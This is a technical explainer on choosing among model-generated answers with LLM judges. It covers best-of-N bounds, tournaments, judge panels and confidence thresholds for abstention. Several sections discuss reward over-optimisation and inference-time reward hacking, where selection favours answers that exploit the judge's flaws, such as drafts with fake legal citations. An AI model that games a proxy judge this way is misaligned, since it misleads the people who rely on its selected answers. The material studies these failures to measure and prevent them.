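The comparison answer may also come from a different model, as when developers compare a chatbot with a strong rival. If that model is at most L times as likely as the generator to write any given answer, the error term in Sriraman and Block's upper bound grows by a factor of L.

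### Sufficient, but far from necessary

Existing judges have error rates far above these limits on similar answers, but they often still help. Landesberg's main judge ordered 55% of pairs correctly, with ties counted as half right, so its pairwise error was around 45%, six times the limit for four candidates. It still recovered 21% of the gain from perfect selection. GPT-5.2's error was about 30%, four times the limit, and it recovered 69% of the gain.

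The gap arises because the guarantee allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. A pairwise error of 7.5% could come entirely from bad answers that the judge ranks at the top, as in the example with the fake citations. More often, errors are spread over all kinds of answers, and many swap two answers of nearly equal quality. In the normal model, a pairwise error of 7.5% corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of 0.97, and the judge would recover 97% of the possible gain.

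Even when the errors are at the top of the ranking, the guaranteed win rate is lower than the actual one. In the fake-citation example, the guaranteed rate is 72% for four drafts and 62% for 16, while the actual rates are 77% and 80%. For 64 drafts there is no guarantee, although the pick still wins 52% of the time.

If the human standard is a randomly chosen person, disagreement among people can make the required error impossible to achieve. On the MT-Bench pairs, a judge can agree with such a person at most 89% of the time, so its error is at least 11%, but the formula never permits more than 8.3%, whatever N is. Those pairs came from different chatbots, so they were probably easier to judge than pairs from a single model.

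So a team that can show a pairwise error below 2.8% can safely pick from 16 candidates. If the judge's error is 30%, the theorem gives no guarantee. That is not a reason to stop using the judge, but the team has to measure the quality of the picks directly.

### Sampling from the top of the list

Without further assumptions, no selection method can improve much on Sriraman and Block's bound, because they prove a lower bound that matches it up to a logarithmic factor. They construct cases in which the judge gives no special credit to a small group of excellent answers. Any method that uses only the judge's scores must neglect some such group, while the better model often produces answers from that group. Best-of-N with a suitable N is therefore close to optimal for win rate.

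Too large an N still does harm, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids it:

1. Draw N answers and rank them by the judge's score.
2. Keep the top 1/M of them.
3. Return one of those at random.

This makes no answer more than M times likelier than before, so the error term becomes M × δ and stays the same however large N is. The human win rate, again without ties, is at least

1 − 1/(2M) − 1/N − M × δ

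In the fake-citation example with 100 drafts and M = 5, the top fifth contains 20 drafts. On average, one of the 100 has a fake citation, so the chance of returning it is 5% instead of 63%. The tenant's average score is about 0.72, slightly higher than best-of-N achieves with any number of drafts. The guaranteed win rate is 79%, compared with 74% for best-of-N at its best N.

The drawback is that a good judge's first choice is usually discarded. Plain best-of-N would work better with a judge that makes no serious errors at the top. The right M depends on δ. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where people don't need to increase N freely.

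### Why the two papers disagree about best-of-N

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is suboptimal, and Sriraman and Block that it is optimal. Both are right, because they measure different things.

Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to 1% of drafts and can't tell them apart. A tenth of these are outstanding, and the tenant scores them at 1.0. The tenant scores the rest at 0.6, which is still higher than any draft outside the group. Picking a 0.6 draft instead of an outstanding one lowers the tenant's score by 0.4, but it lowers the win rate against a random draft by only half a percentage point, from 99.95% to 99.45%. Huang and colleagues' unfavourable cases for best-of-N depend on large score differences among rare answers, and such differences barely affect the win rate.

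The measures of judge error also differ, and a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other. Doubling all of the judge's scores leaves the pairwise error unchanged but can make the squared error very large. If half of all answers have almost the same human score, a tiny amount of noise in the judge's scores scrambles their order. Sriraman and Block build such a case, in which the squared error is as small as one likes but the pairwise error stays above 6%.

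Sriraman and Block use another constructed case to show that the cautious algorithm that is optimal for expected score can be worse for win rate, by an arbitrarily large factor, than sampling from the top 1/M. Neither method is therefore safer in general.

The win rate suits most emails and essays, but it has a serious weakness because it ignores how bad a losing draft is. A draft that is slightly worse than the alternative and a draft that gets the tenant evicted both count as one loss. Where a rare answer could do real harm, as in medical or legal advice, a guarantee on expected score is worth the stronger assumptions it requires. The two standards are equivalent for right-or-wrong answers, so the papers' results agree there.

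### Does quality really fall as N grows?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement, and optimised answers against other reward models that imitated it. The gold score followed a regular curve as optimisation increased, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Larger generators gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked after a similar amount.

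*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes the curve easier to predict by also relating performance to the amount of preference data used to train the imitating model. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and imitators of 0.6 to 4 billion, its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Both studies measure agreement with another model, so they show how over-optimisation develops but not how soon it begins when the standard is human preferences.

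Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, for the methods they study, the expected true score has at most one peak as N grows. Once the score starts to fall, increasing N further won't raise it again, which makes N easier to tune. Finding the peak still requires some true scores, which for preferences means human labels.

The decline may also start only at numbers of candidates too large to matter in practice. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gains were still growing at 40 candidates, though the judges had the same list of criteria as the final grader.

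A popular remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks at random but gives higher-scoring answers a higher probability. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) find in theory and in experiments that it reduces over-optimisation, especially when the judge is poor. The benefit was smaller in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots. Larger candidate sets increasingly led to the choice of actions with inflated scores. The paper tested four degrees of softness with 75 candidates on 60 test cases, and none was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding rule violations under every type of judge error.

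### Right-or-wrong answers

If an answer is either right or wrong, the limit on selection has a simple form. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers at a rate t (true positives) and wrong ones at a rate f (false positives). Among the answers that the judge accepts, the share that are right is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

A system that returns a random accepted answer can't be right more often than the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar gives the exact success rate as this share multiplied by the probability that the judge accepts at least one of the N answers. Increasing N raises that probability towards 1 but doesn't change the share.

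With t = 90%, the limits are:

| Generator is right | Limit if f = 10% | Limit if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
| 20% of the time | 69% | 96% |
| 5% of the time | 32% | 83% |

In the middle row with f = 10%, 16 candidates give a 97% chance that at least one is right, but the system returns a right answer only 69% of the time, and adding more candidates barely raises that rate. The limit on accuracy is lowest on hard questions, where people most want selection to help.

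Rejecting right answers also lowers the limit. In the middle row with f = 10%, halving t to 45% cuts the limit from 69% to 53%, the same as doubling f to 20%. But if the judge never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some right ones only means that the system needs more candidates, and with enough of them it returns a right answer every time.

Iyengar shows that with N candidates and a false positive rate of f, false positives reduce the success rate by at most N × f compared with a judge that never accepts a wrong answer. With four candidates and f = 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points.

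Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this limit in programming. They had models write code until it passed a benchmark's basic tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more code that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

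In mathematics, a check of the final answer can accept a solution with faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic checks with manual ones and found a gap between their results at every N. The false-positive rate was higher on harder benchmarks.

Adding judges may not remove the false positives. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Choosing the most common answer, which requires no judge, also often misses a correct one. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered problems from the MATH benchmark many times, at least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

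### The judge's highest scores decide the outcome

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so its accuracy for large N depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this using the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold changes. The strictest thresholds are at the lower left of the curve, where both rates are near zero.

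If k is the slope of the curve at that point, accuracy for very large N approaches

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

A slope of 9 means a right answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score. With p = 20%, the limit is again 69%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

With two candidates, by contrast, accuracy depends on the area under the whole curve, which is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being right and the area is 0.8, best-of-two raises accuracy to 29.6%. Two judges with the same area give the same accuracy with two candidates, but their accuracy may differ greatly with 100.

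Accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Over-optimisation requires the slope to increase somewhere, which can happen when the judge gives its highest scores to confident answers that are wrong.

Dorner and colleagues tested the formula with LLM judges that scored answers to school mathematics problems from 0 to 10. For individual questions, they estimated the curve from 1,000 scored answers and closely predicted the accuracy of best-of-N. Over the full set of problems, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few candidates, and their results diverged only as the number of candidates grew.

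They also prove that for any judge whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, and for any N, there are other judges with almost the same accuracy up to N candidates whose accuracy later rises to 100% or falls to zero. A successful trial with four candidates is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will do with 100. Labels on randomly chosen answers don't help much either, because few of them will be among the judge's top 1%. A team that plans to use many candidates would learn more by labelling the answers that its judge scores highest.

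## When a judge only slightly better than chance is enough

In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that a judge that orders 40% of pairs wrongly can still find a right answer almost every time. That error rate is far too high for best-of-N selection to come with a guarantee. Their method compares answers repeatedly instead of scoring them, and their theorem requires the judge to do better than chance on every pair of a right and a wrong answer.

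### The knockout tournament

The algorithm generates N answers to a question and pairs them at random. The judge compares each pair K times, and the answer with more votes advances to the next round. A coin toss settles ties. The rounds continue until one answer is left. With 16 answers, there are four rounds and 15 matches.

The theorem has two assumptions, both about a single question. The generator must give a right answer with some probability g above zero. When the judge compares any right answer with any wrong one, each call must pick the right one with probability at least a, where a is above one half, independently of the other calls. Then

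P(the winner is wrong) ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(a − ½)²)

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds. The proof takes four steps:

1. The probability that all N answers are wrong is at most (1 − g)^N.
2. In a match between a right and a wrong answer, the vote goes wrong only if the share of correct verdicts, which should be at least a on average, comes out at one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2K(a − ½)²).
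3. If at least one answer is right, follow its path through the bracket to the final. In each match on this path, a right answer meets either a wrong one, which it beats unless the vote goes wrong, or another right one, in which case a right answer goes through anyway. The tournament can therefore fail only if a vote goes wrong in one of the ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches on the path.
4. Adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

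With 16 candidates and an accuracy of 60%, the judging error is at most 4 × exp(−0.02K). Setting this to 2% gives K = ln(200)/0.02, or about 265 comparisons per match and 3,975 in all. If the generator is right 20% of the time, there is also a 2.8% chance that none of the 16 answers is right, so the total risk is below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose, and an exact calculation lowers K to about 160.

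The cost depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For 16 candidates and a judging error of 2%, the bound requires:

| Accuracy of one comparison | Comparisons per match | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,060 | 15,900 |
| 60% | 265 | 3,975 |
| 70% | 67 | 1,005 |
| 80% | 30 | 450 |
| 90% | 17 | 255 |

The number of candidates matters much less. With 1,024 candidates and 60% accuracy, K rises only from 265 to 311, because a right answer has to win only ten matches to be selected.

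A second theorem covers the case where K stays fixed and N grows. If a share s of the answers in one round are right, the expected share in the next round is at least s + (2a − 1)s(1 − s) with one comparison per match. If 20% of the initial answers are right and a = 60%, the final answer is guaranteed to be right at least 35% of the time with 16 candidates, 64% with 1,024 and 94% with about a million, though repeating the comparisons in each match would take far less compute.

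The same proof works for preferences if the judge picks the tenant's favourite draft over each of the others more than half the time. The first term then disappears, because one of the drafts is always the favourite. But in the heating example, the judge scored the polished draft B above the tenant's favourite, A. If it also picks B over A in most direct comparisons, more calls make it more likely that B is chosen over A.

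### Better than chance on every pair

The tournament theorem is consistent with the bounds that weaken as N grows, because those bounds assume only a small average error. A judge that is right 60% of the time on every pair meets the theorem's requirement, but the judge that ranked drafts with fake legal citations above all others does not, even though its average error was small.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is restrictive and offer a league as an alternative. The judge compares each answer with K randomly chosen opponents, and the answer with the highest average win rate wins. This can pick the right answer even when the judge is usually wrong about some pairs. In one of their examples, the right answer A loses to the wrong answer B 60% of the time, but it beats the much more common wrong answer C 90% of the time, while B and C are evenly matched. A has the highest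 average win rate, at 72% compared with 52% for B.

The league can pick a wrong answer even when the judge usually prefers the right one to each alternative. If A beats both wrong answers 60% of the time but B beats C 90% of the time, B wins the league because its average win rate is higher, whereas a knockout with enough comparisons would favour A. The league's guarantee also requires many candidates. With the 20-point lead from the first example, the bound on the failure probability falls to 100% or below only when there are more than 1,600 candidates.

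### What the experiments tested

Chen and colleagues tried the knockout on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With a mix of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as both generator and judge, accuracy rose from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64. A knockout among eight answers from this mix, which takes about 40 calls, beat a majority vote among 64 answers. On a harder subset of the questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B went from 60% to 72% with 16 answers.

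Accuracy can level off below 100% without contradicting the theorem, because some questions violate the theorem's assumptions. The researchers selected questions on which the generators were sometimes right and the judges seemed to do better than chance, then ran the tournament again. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off.

The experiments used two or four comparisons per match, and more made little difference. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's low temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness in its verdicts. Two comparisons were enough to show each pair in both orders, and four were enough to do this with both models. The gains therefore came from having more candidates, and the experiments don't show what hundreds of independent comparisons would achieve.

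### Errors that repeat

Suppose that one judge is right 80% of the time on every pair, with a fresh chance of error on each call. A second judge is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but a majority vote over repeated calls separates them:

| Calls per pair | Fresh errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% |
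| 5 | 94% | 80% |
| 11 | 99% | 80% |

In a knockout among 16 drafts with one call per match, either judge picks the favourite about 41% of the time, assuming the second judge's bad pairs are scattered at random. With 11 calls per match, the first judge picks it 95% of the time, but the second stays at 41%.

One real judge's results were close to this 80/20 split. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether an agent's work met a stated requirement, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each coding item at temperature 1. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of items, and on those items a vote over seven calls was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single call was right 10.5% of the time and a vote over nine calls was never right.

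The final zero follows from how the researchers sorted the items, because this group contains the ones that most of the nine calls got wrong. The 10.5% is more informative because it means the judge gave the same wrong verdict about nine times in ten. The judge's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell by 3.6 points with nine. The other five judges gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points on coding from nine votes, and most of that gain came within the first three to five votes.

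### How often verdicts repeat

Asking a judge the same question twice is a simple way to test whether it makes errors independently each time. If it does, a judge with 80% accuracy would give two different verdicts on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, and one with 60% accuracy would do so on 48%.

Judges at temperature 0 are much steadier than this. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated identical requests ten times on standard chatbot benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time. On one benchmark, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's flips were concentrated in a minority of close calls, where the rate was about 40%. Repeating the judgment can help on those pairs, but they may also be the ones where people care least about the outcome.

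A higher temperature makes verdicts vary more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the flip rate from 2.8% to 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and from 7.9% to 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. The 70% figure is close to what a judge with 80% accuracy would produce if its errors were independent from run to run. However, voting over these varied verdicts helps only if the right verdict is the more common one.

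Some inconsistency comes from the order of the answers rather than from sampling. Feng and colleagues tested a small Qwen3 model on hard questions, and its verdicts depended on the order for 37.9% of pairs at both temperature 0.1 and 0.9. Asking again in the same order would not remove that error.

These results suggest that most errors at low temperature are repeated. A judge that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs but changes its verdict on only 5% must make most of its errors consistently.

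### Cycles in judges' preferences

If a person can rank three answers, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must be wrong about at least one pair. In a knockout tournament among these answers, the random draw determines the winner, no matter how many times the judge repeats each comparison and gives the same verdict.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in SummEval, a dataset of news summaries with human ratings. Four older judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three calls per pair. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33% to 67% of documents contained at least one cycle. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic. The share of documents is much higher because each document has 56 triples, and one cycle is enough to count it. Many of these cycles may involve only summaries that had no chance of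 winning, in which case they would not affect which summary is picked.

The low rate per triple is also evidence of repeated errors. If each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, a triple is cyclic with probability p(1 − p). For a judge that is right 80% of the time and takes the majority of three votes, this is about 9%, more than twice the highest rate that Gupta and Kumar found for coherence. But a judge with few cycles can still disagree with people often. Only 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, yet its ranking of the eight summarisation systems matched the human order on 15 of 28 pairs.

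Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the cycles by finding the ranking that reversed the fewest verdicts. Such a ranking is consistent but can still be wrong, and it brought the system rankings closer to the human one than counting wins did for one judge out of four.

### Panels of different judges

If one judge repeats its errors, an alternative is to ask a panel of different models, but the panel can't cancel errors that its members share.

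Researchers summarise the extent of this sharing with an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many judges are on the panel. It measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the standard. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an estimated 94% for nine independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.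 The pattern was similar for pairs of chatbot answers, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%.

More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the same benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

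Peng and colleagues found less overlap. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. This is still more than chance would produce, since two independent judges that each err on 8% of items would share only about 4% of their combined errors. The overlap may be lower here because the task sets a precise requirement, which leaves less room for a shared taste in answers.

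Combining strong and weak models makes a panel more diverse but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a dataset of safety preferences, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

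Other results are also mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product data, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still beat every individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, at three times the cost.

A panel is most useful to a team that has no labels to show which judge is best. Kohli's panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. With labels, the team can often do as well by choosing one strong judge. The stable methods Kohli tested for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, because no weighting can recover a right verdict that none of the judges gave.

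### Voting over selections

A system can also vote over selected answers instead of verdicts. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-N may pick a different winner from a new set of candidates. On about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, best-of-64 found the right answer with a probability between 10% and 90%. If the right answer is the most likely winner, a vote over many selections will find it more reliably than a single selection.

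Running best-of-N many times would take a lot of compute, so the method reuses one set of N scored solutions. It draws thousands of random subsets of size m, with replacement, takes the highest-scoring solution in each, and returns the most common final answer among the winners. This requires no further calls to the generator or the judge. m must be much smaller than N. With m = N, the top-scoring solution would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win every time it appeared, so the method would return the best-of-N answer.

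Majority-of-the-Bests beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of dataset, generator and reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B and one of the reward models, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from best-of-N's 51.6% to 62.9%, but a majority vote without a judge reached 60.7%. The method can help even when the judge always gives the same text the same score, because the judge's errors may differ between solutions that reach the same answer.

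The vote lowers the chance of a right answer when a wrong answer is the most likely winner. Suppose best-of-m returns the right answer 40% of the time. If two wrong answers each win 30% of the time, voting makes the right one nearly certain to win. But if a single wrong answer wins 45% of the time, voting makes that one nearly certain to win, and the chance of success falls from 40% to nearly zero.

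The method also requires final answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two solutions to a math problem can both end in 42, but a tenant's four emails are all different, so a vote for one would not count toward any other.

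## Guaranteeing agreement on pairs by letting the judge abstain

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 of 100 pairs of emails. They agree on 56 (93%) of the 60 pairs where the judge is most confident, but on only 24 of the other 40. If the judge decides only those 60 and leaves the rest to a person, 93% of its verdicts match the person's, without any change to the model.

Jung and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. The judge gives a verdict when its confidence c is at least a threshold λ, and abstains otherwise. The user chooses a tolerable disagreement rate α, and the method looks for a threshold at which

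P(judge agrees with human | c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee covers only the pairs on which the judge does not abstain. The human preference for a pair is the majority's choice if several people labelled it, or one person's choice if only one did.

### Simulated annotators

The threshold is useful only if confidence rises with agreement. Two obvious measures of confidence are the probability the model assigns to its verdict and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Both were far too high. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with pairs of answers, each differed from the actual agreement rate by about 22 percentage points on average. In comparisons of a verdict people agreed with and one they disagreed with, the probability from the small open model Mistral-7B was higher for the first only 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

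Jung and colleagues' alternative, simulated annotators, has the model imitate several people:

1. Take five annotators and five labelled examples from each.
2. Show the model one annotator's examples, ask it to predict that person's choice on the new pair, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Do the same for the other four annotators and average the probabilities.
4. Return the answer with the higher average, and use that average as the confidence.

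If the five probabilities for draft A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the five "annotators" are five different sets of examples.

This cut GPT-4's average gap from 22 points to 9.5, and raised Mistral's 46% to 63%. But imitating real people explains only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, GPT-4's gap was still only 11 points, so about 85% of the gain on AlpacaEval came without any real preferences in the prompt. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, the share was about 75%.

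Agreement among the simulated annotators is also weak evidence by itself, because one model produces all of them. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which uses LLM judges to predict the winners of A/B tests, warns that a panel's agreement can merely reflect a prior belief. The guarantee holds even if the simulation is unrealistic, because the threshold is chosen using real human labels, but a poor confidence score makes the judge abstain more often.

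### The binomial bound and the cost in labels

To set the threshold, a team runs the judge on a calibration set of human-labelled pairs. At a given λ, the judge accepts n of them and disagrees with the human label on k. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound. If the cases are independent draws, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound is

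R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With δ = 5% and 100 accepted cases, four disagreements give a bound of 8.9%, which is enough to certify at most 10% disagreement. Five disagreements give 10.2%, which isn't.

If there are no disagreements, the probability in the formula is (1 − R)ⁿ, so the team needs n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α). The table shows how many accepted, labelled cases it takes to certify each limit with 95% confidence.

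| Disagreements observed | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The first row is the best case, for two reasons. First, only accepted cases count, so if the judge accepts 30% of pairs, getting 299 accepted cases takes about 1,000 labels. Second, a judge whose true disagreement rate is close to the limit will seldom get through the calibration set without a disagreement. If the true rate is 5% and the team wants to certify 10%, it succeeds 23% of the time with 29 accepted cases, 44% with 100 and 80% with 200. A few hundred labels is therefore a more realistic estimate than 29.

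### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If a team tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, each threshold tried is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. For a hundred thresholds, this raises the 29 cases in the table to 73.

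Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. They start with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step as long as the bound stays at or below α. When a threshold fails, they stop and use the last one that passed.

This needs no correction. Consider the first threshold in the sequence whose true disagreement rate is above α. The procedure can end at a bad threshold only if it gets past this one, and the chance of that is at most δ. (The proof in the paper treats a single threshold, so this step is needed to cover the one the procedure selects.)

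The procedure stops at once if its first threshold admits too few calibration cases. If only five cases have a confidence of 0.999 or more, the bound with δ = 10% is still 37% even when the judge gets all five right. The sequence therefore has to begin at a threshold that admits enough cases for the test to pass, which means at least 22 when α and δ are both 10%.

The theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, people agree with at least a fraction 1 − α of the verdicts the judge gives at the selected threshold. This probability is over the draw of the calibration set, so a team that draws an unlucky set keeps the same bad threshold for every future batch and can't detect the problem from the calibration data.

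The rate 1 − α is also only an average, and verdicts that barely clear the threshold will usually be less reliable than the rest.

### Cheap judges first

When one judge abstains on a case, the case can go to a stronger judge before it goes to a person. Jung and colleagues' cascade uses Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo. They calibrate Mistral on the whole calibration set, GPT-3.5 on the cases where Mistral abstained, and GPT-4 on the cases where both abstained.

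Each judge gets a third of δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one of them does. The chance of that is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ. The smaller share makes each test harder to pass. With α and δ at 10%, a judge with no disagreements needs at least 33 accepted cases instead of 22.

The researchers tested the cascade on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 10% and about 400 to 500 calibration pairs. Auto-J, the third dataset, is a benchmark for LLM judges that includes ties.

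| Dataset | GPT-4 agreement without abstention | Target | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 76% | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 78% | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, one simulated annotator | 78% | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Auto-J | 63% | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The last column is close to the promised 90% in every row. Simpler rules did much worse. When GPT-4 decided every Chatbot Arena pair on which its stated probability was at least 85%, it accepted 95% of pairs but met the 85% target in only one of a thousand splits. A rule that chose the threshold by the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound, met the target about half the time. On the summaries, GPT-4 with that rule accepted 57.7% of pairs, only two points more than the cascade, so the bound seems to lower acceptance only slightly.

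At the 85% target, the two cheaper models gave 82.5% of the accepted verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but with five simulated annotators the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Most teams would probably do better with one simulated annotator, which made the cascade cost about a third less than GPT-4 and lowered the acceptance rate only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### SCOPE: both answer orders and an average guarantee

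*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both the confidence score and the kind of guarantee. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the method averages its two probabilities that answer A is better. Suppose the probability is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. Either judgment alone looks confident, but the average is 0.55, so the judge will probably abstain.

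The method converts the average p into an uncertainty score, the binary entropy:

s = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0.95. It rises as p gets closer to one half, so it ranks cases exactly as the distance from one half would, and the improvement comes from the averaging.

With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the new score was better for a correct verdict than for an incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators. It also takes two calls instead of five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simulated annotators, because Badshah and colleagues measured the annotators' confidence as the share of five votes that went to the winner, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. The original method averages probabilities instead. The new score also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial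 models don't provide.

SCOPE's calibration rule works like a budget. Every accepted verdict that matches the human label adds α, every one that doesn't costs 1 − α, and the balance must be at least 1. For k disagreements among n accepted cases, this simplifies to

(k + 1) / n ≤ α

SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold that satisfies this condition. If there are no disagreements, certifying a disagreement limit of 10%, 5% or 1% takes 10, 20 or 100 accepted cases, about a third of what the binomial bound requires. With 100 accepted cases and a 10% limit, SCOPE allows nine disagreements, while the binomial bound allows four.

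SCOPE needs fewer labels because its guarantee is weaker. Its stated guarantee is that the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts, divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts, is at most α. Both expectations average over calibration sets as well as future cases, and no δ limits the chance that a particular calibration set gives a bad threshold. Suppose people disagree with 12% of the verdicts accepted at some threshold, when the limit is 10%. With 100 accepted calibration cases, that threshold passes SCOPE's rule 23% of the time and the binomial test 0.5% of the time. An average guarantee may suit someone who calibrates many judges for many tasks, but the binomial guarantee is more useful to a team that calibrates once and relies on the result for a year.

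The proof also has a gap. One step treats the future case as interchangeable with the calibration cases at the selected threshold, but the method chose that threshold to fit the calibration cases alone. The theorem fails as stated for a judge that is wrong 20% of the time and whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The judge's ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, which is enough for SCOPE to accept some cases at a 10% limit. Whatever the selected threshold, 20% of the future verdicts it accepts are wrong. Calibration sets that lead to complete abstention don't lower the ratio, because they add nothing to either expectation. The binomial guarantee still holds for this judge, since it allows a bad threshold in a share δ of calibration sets.

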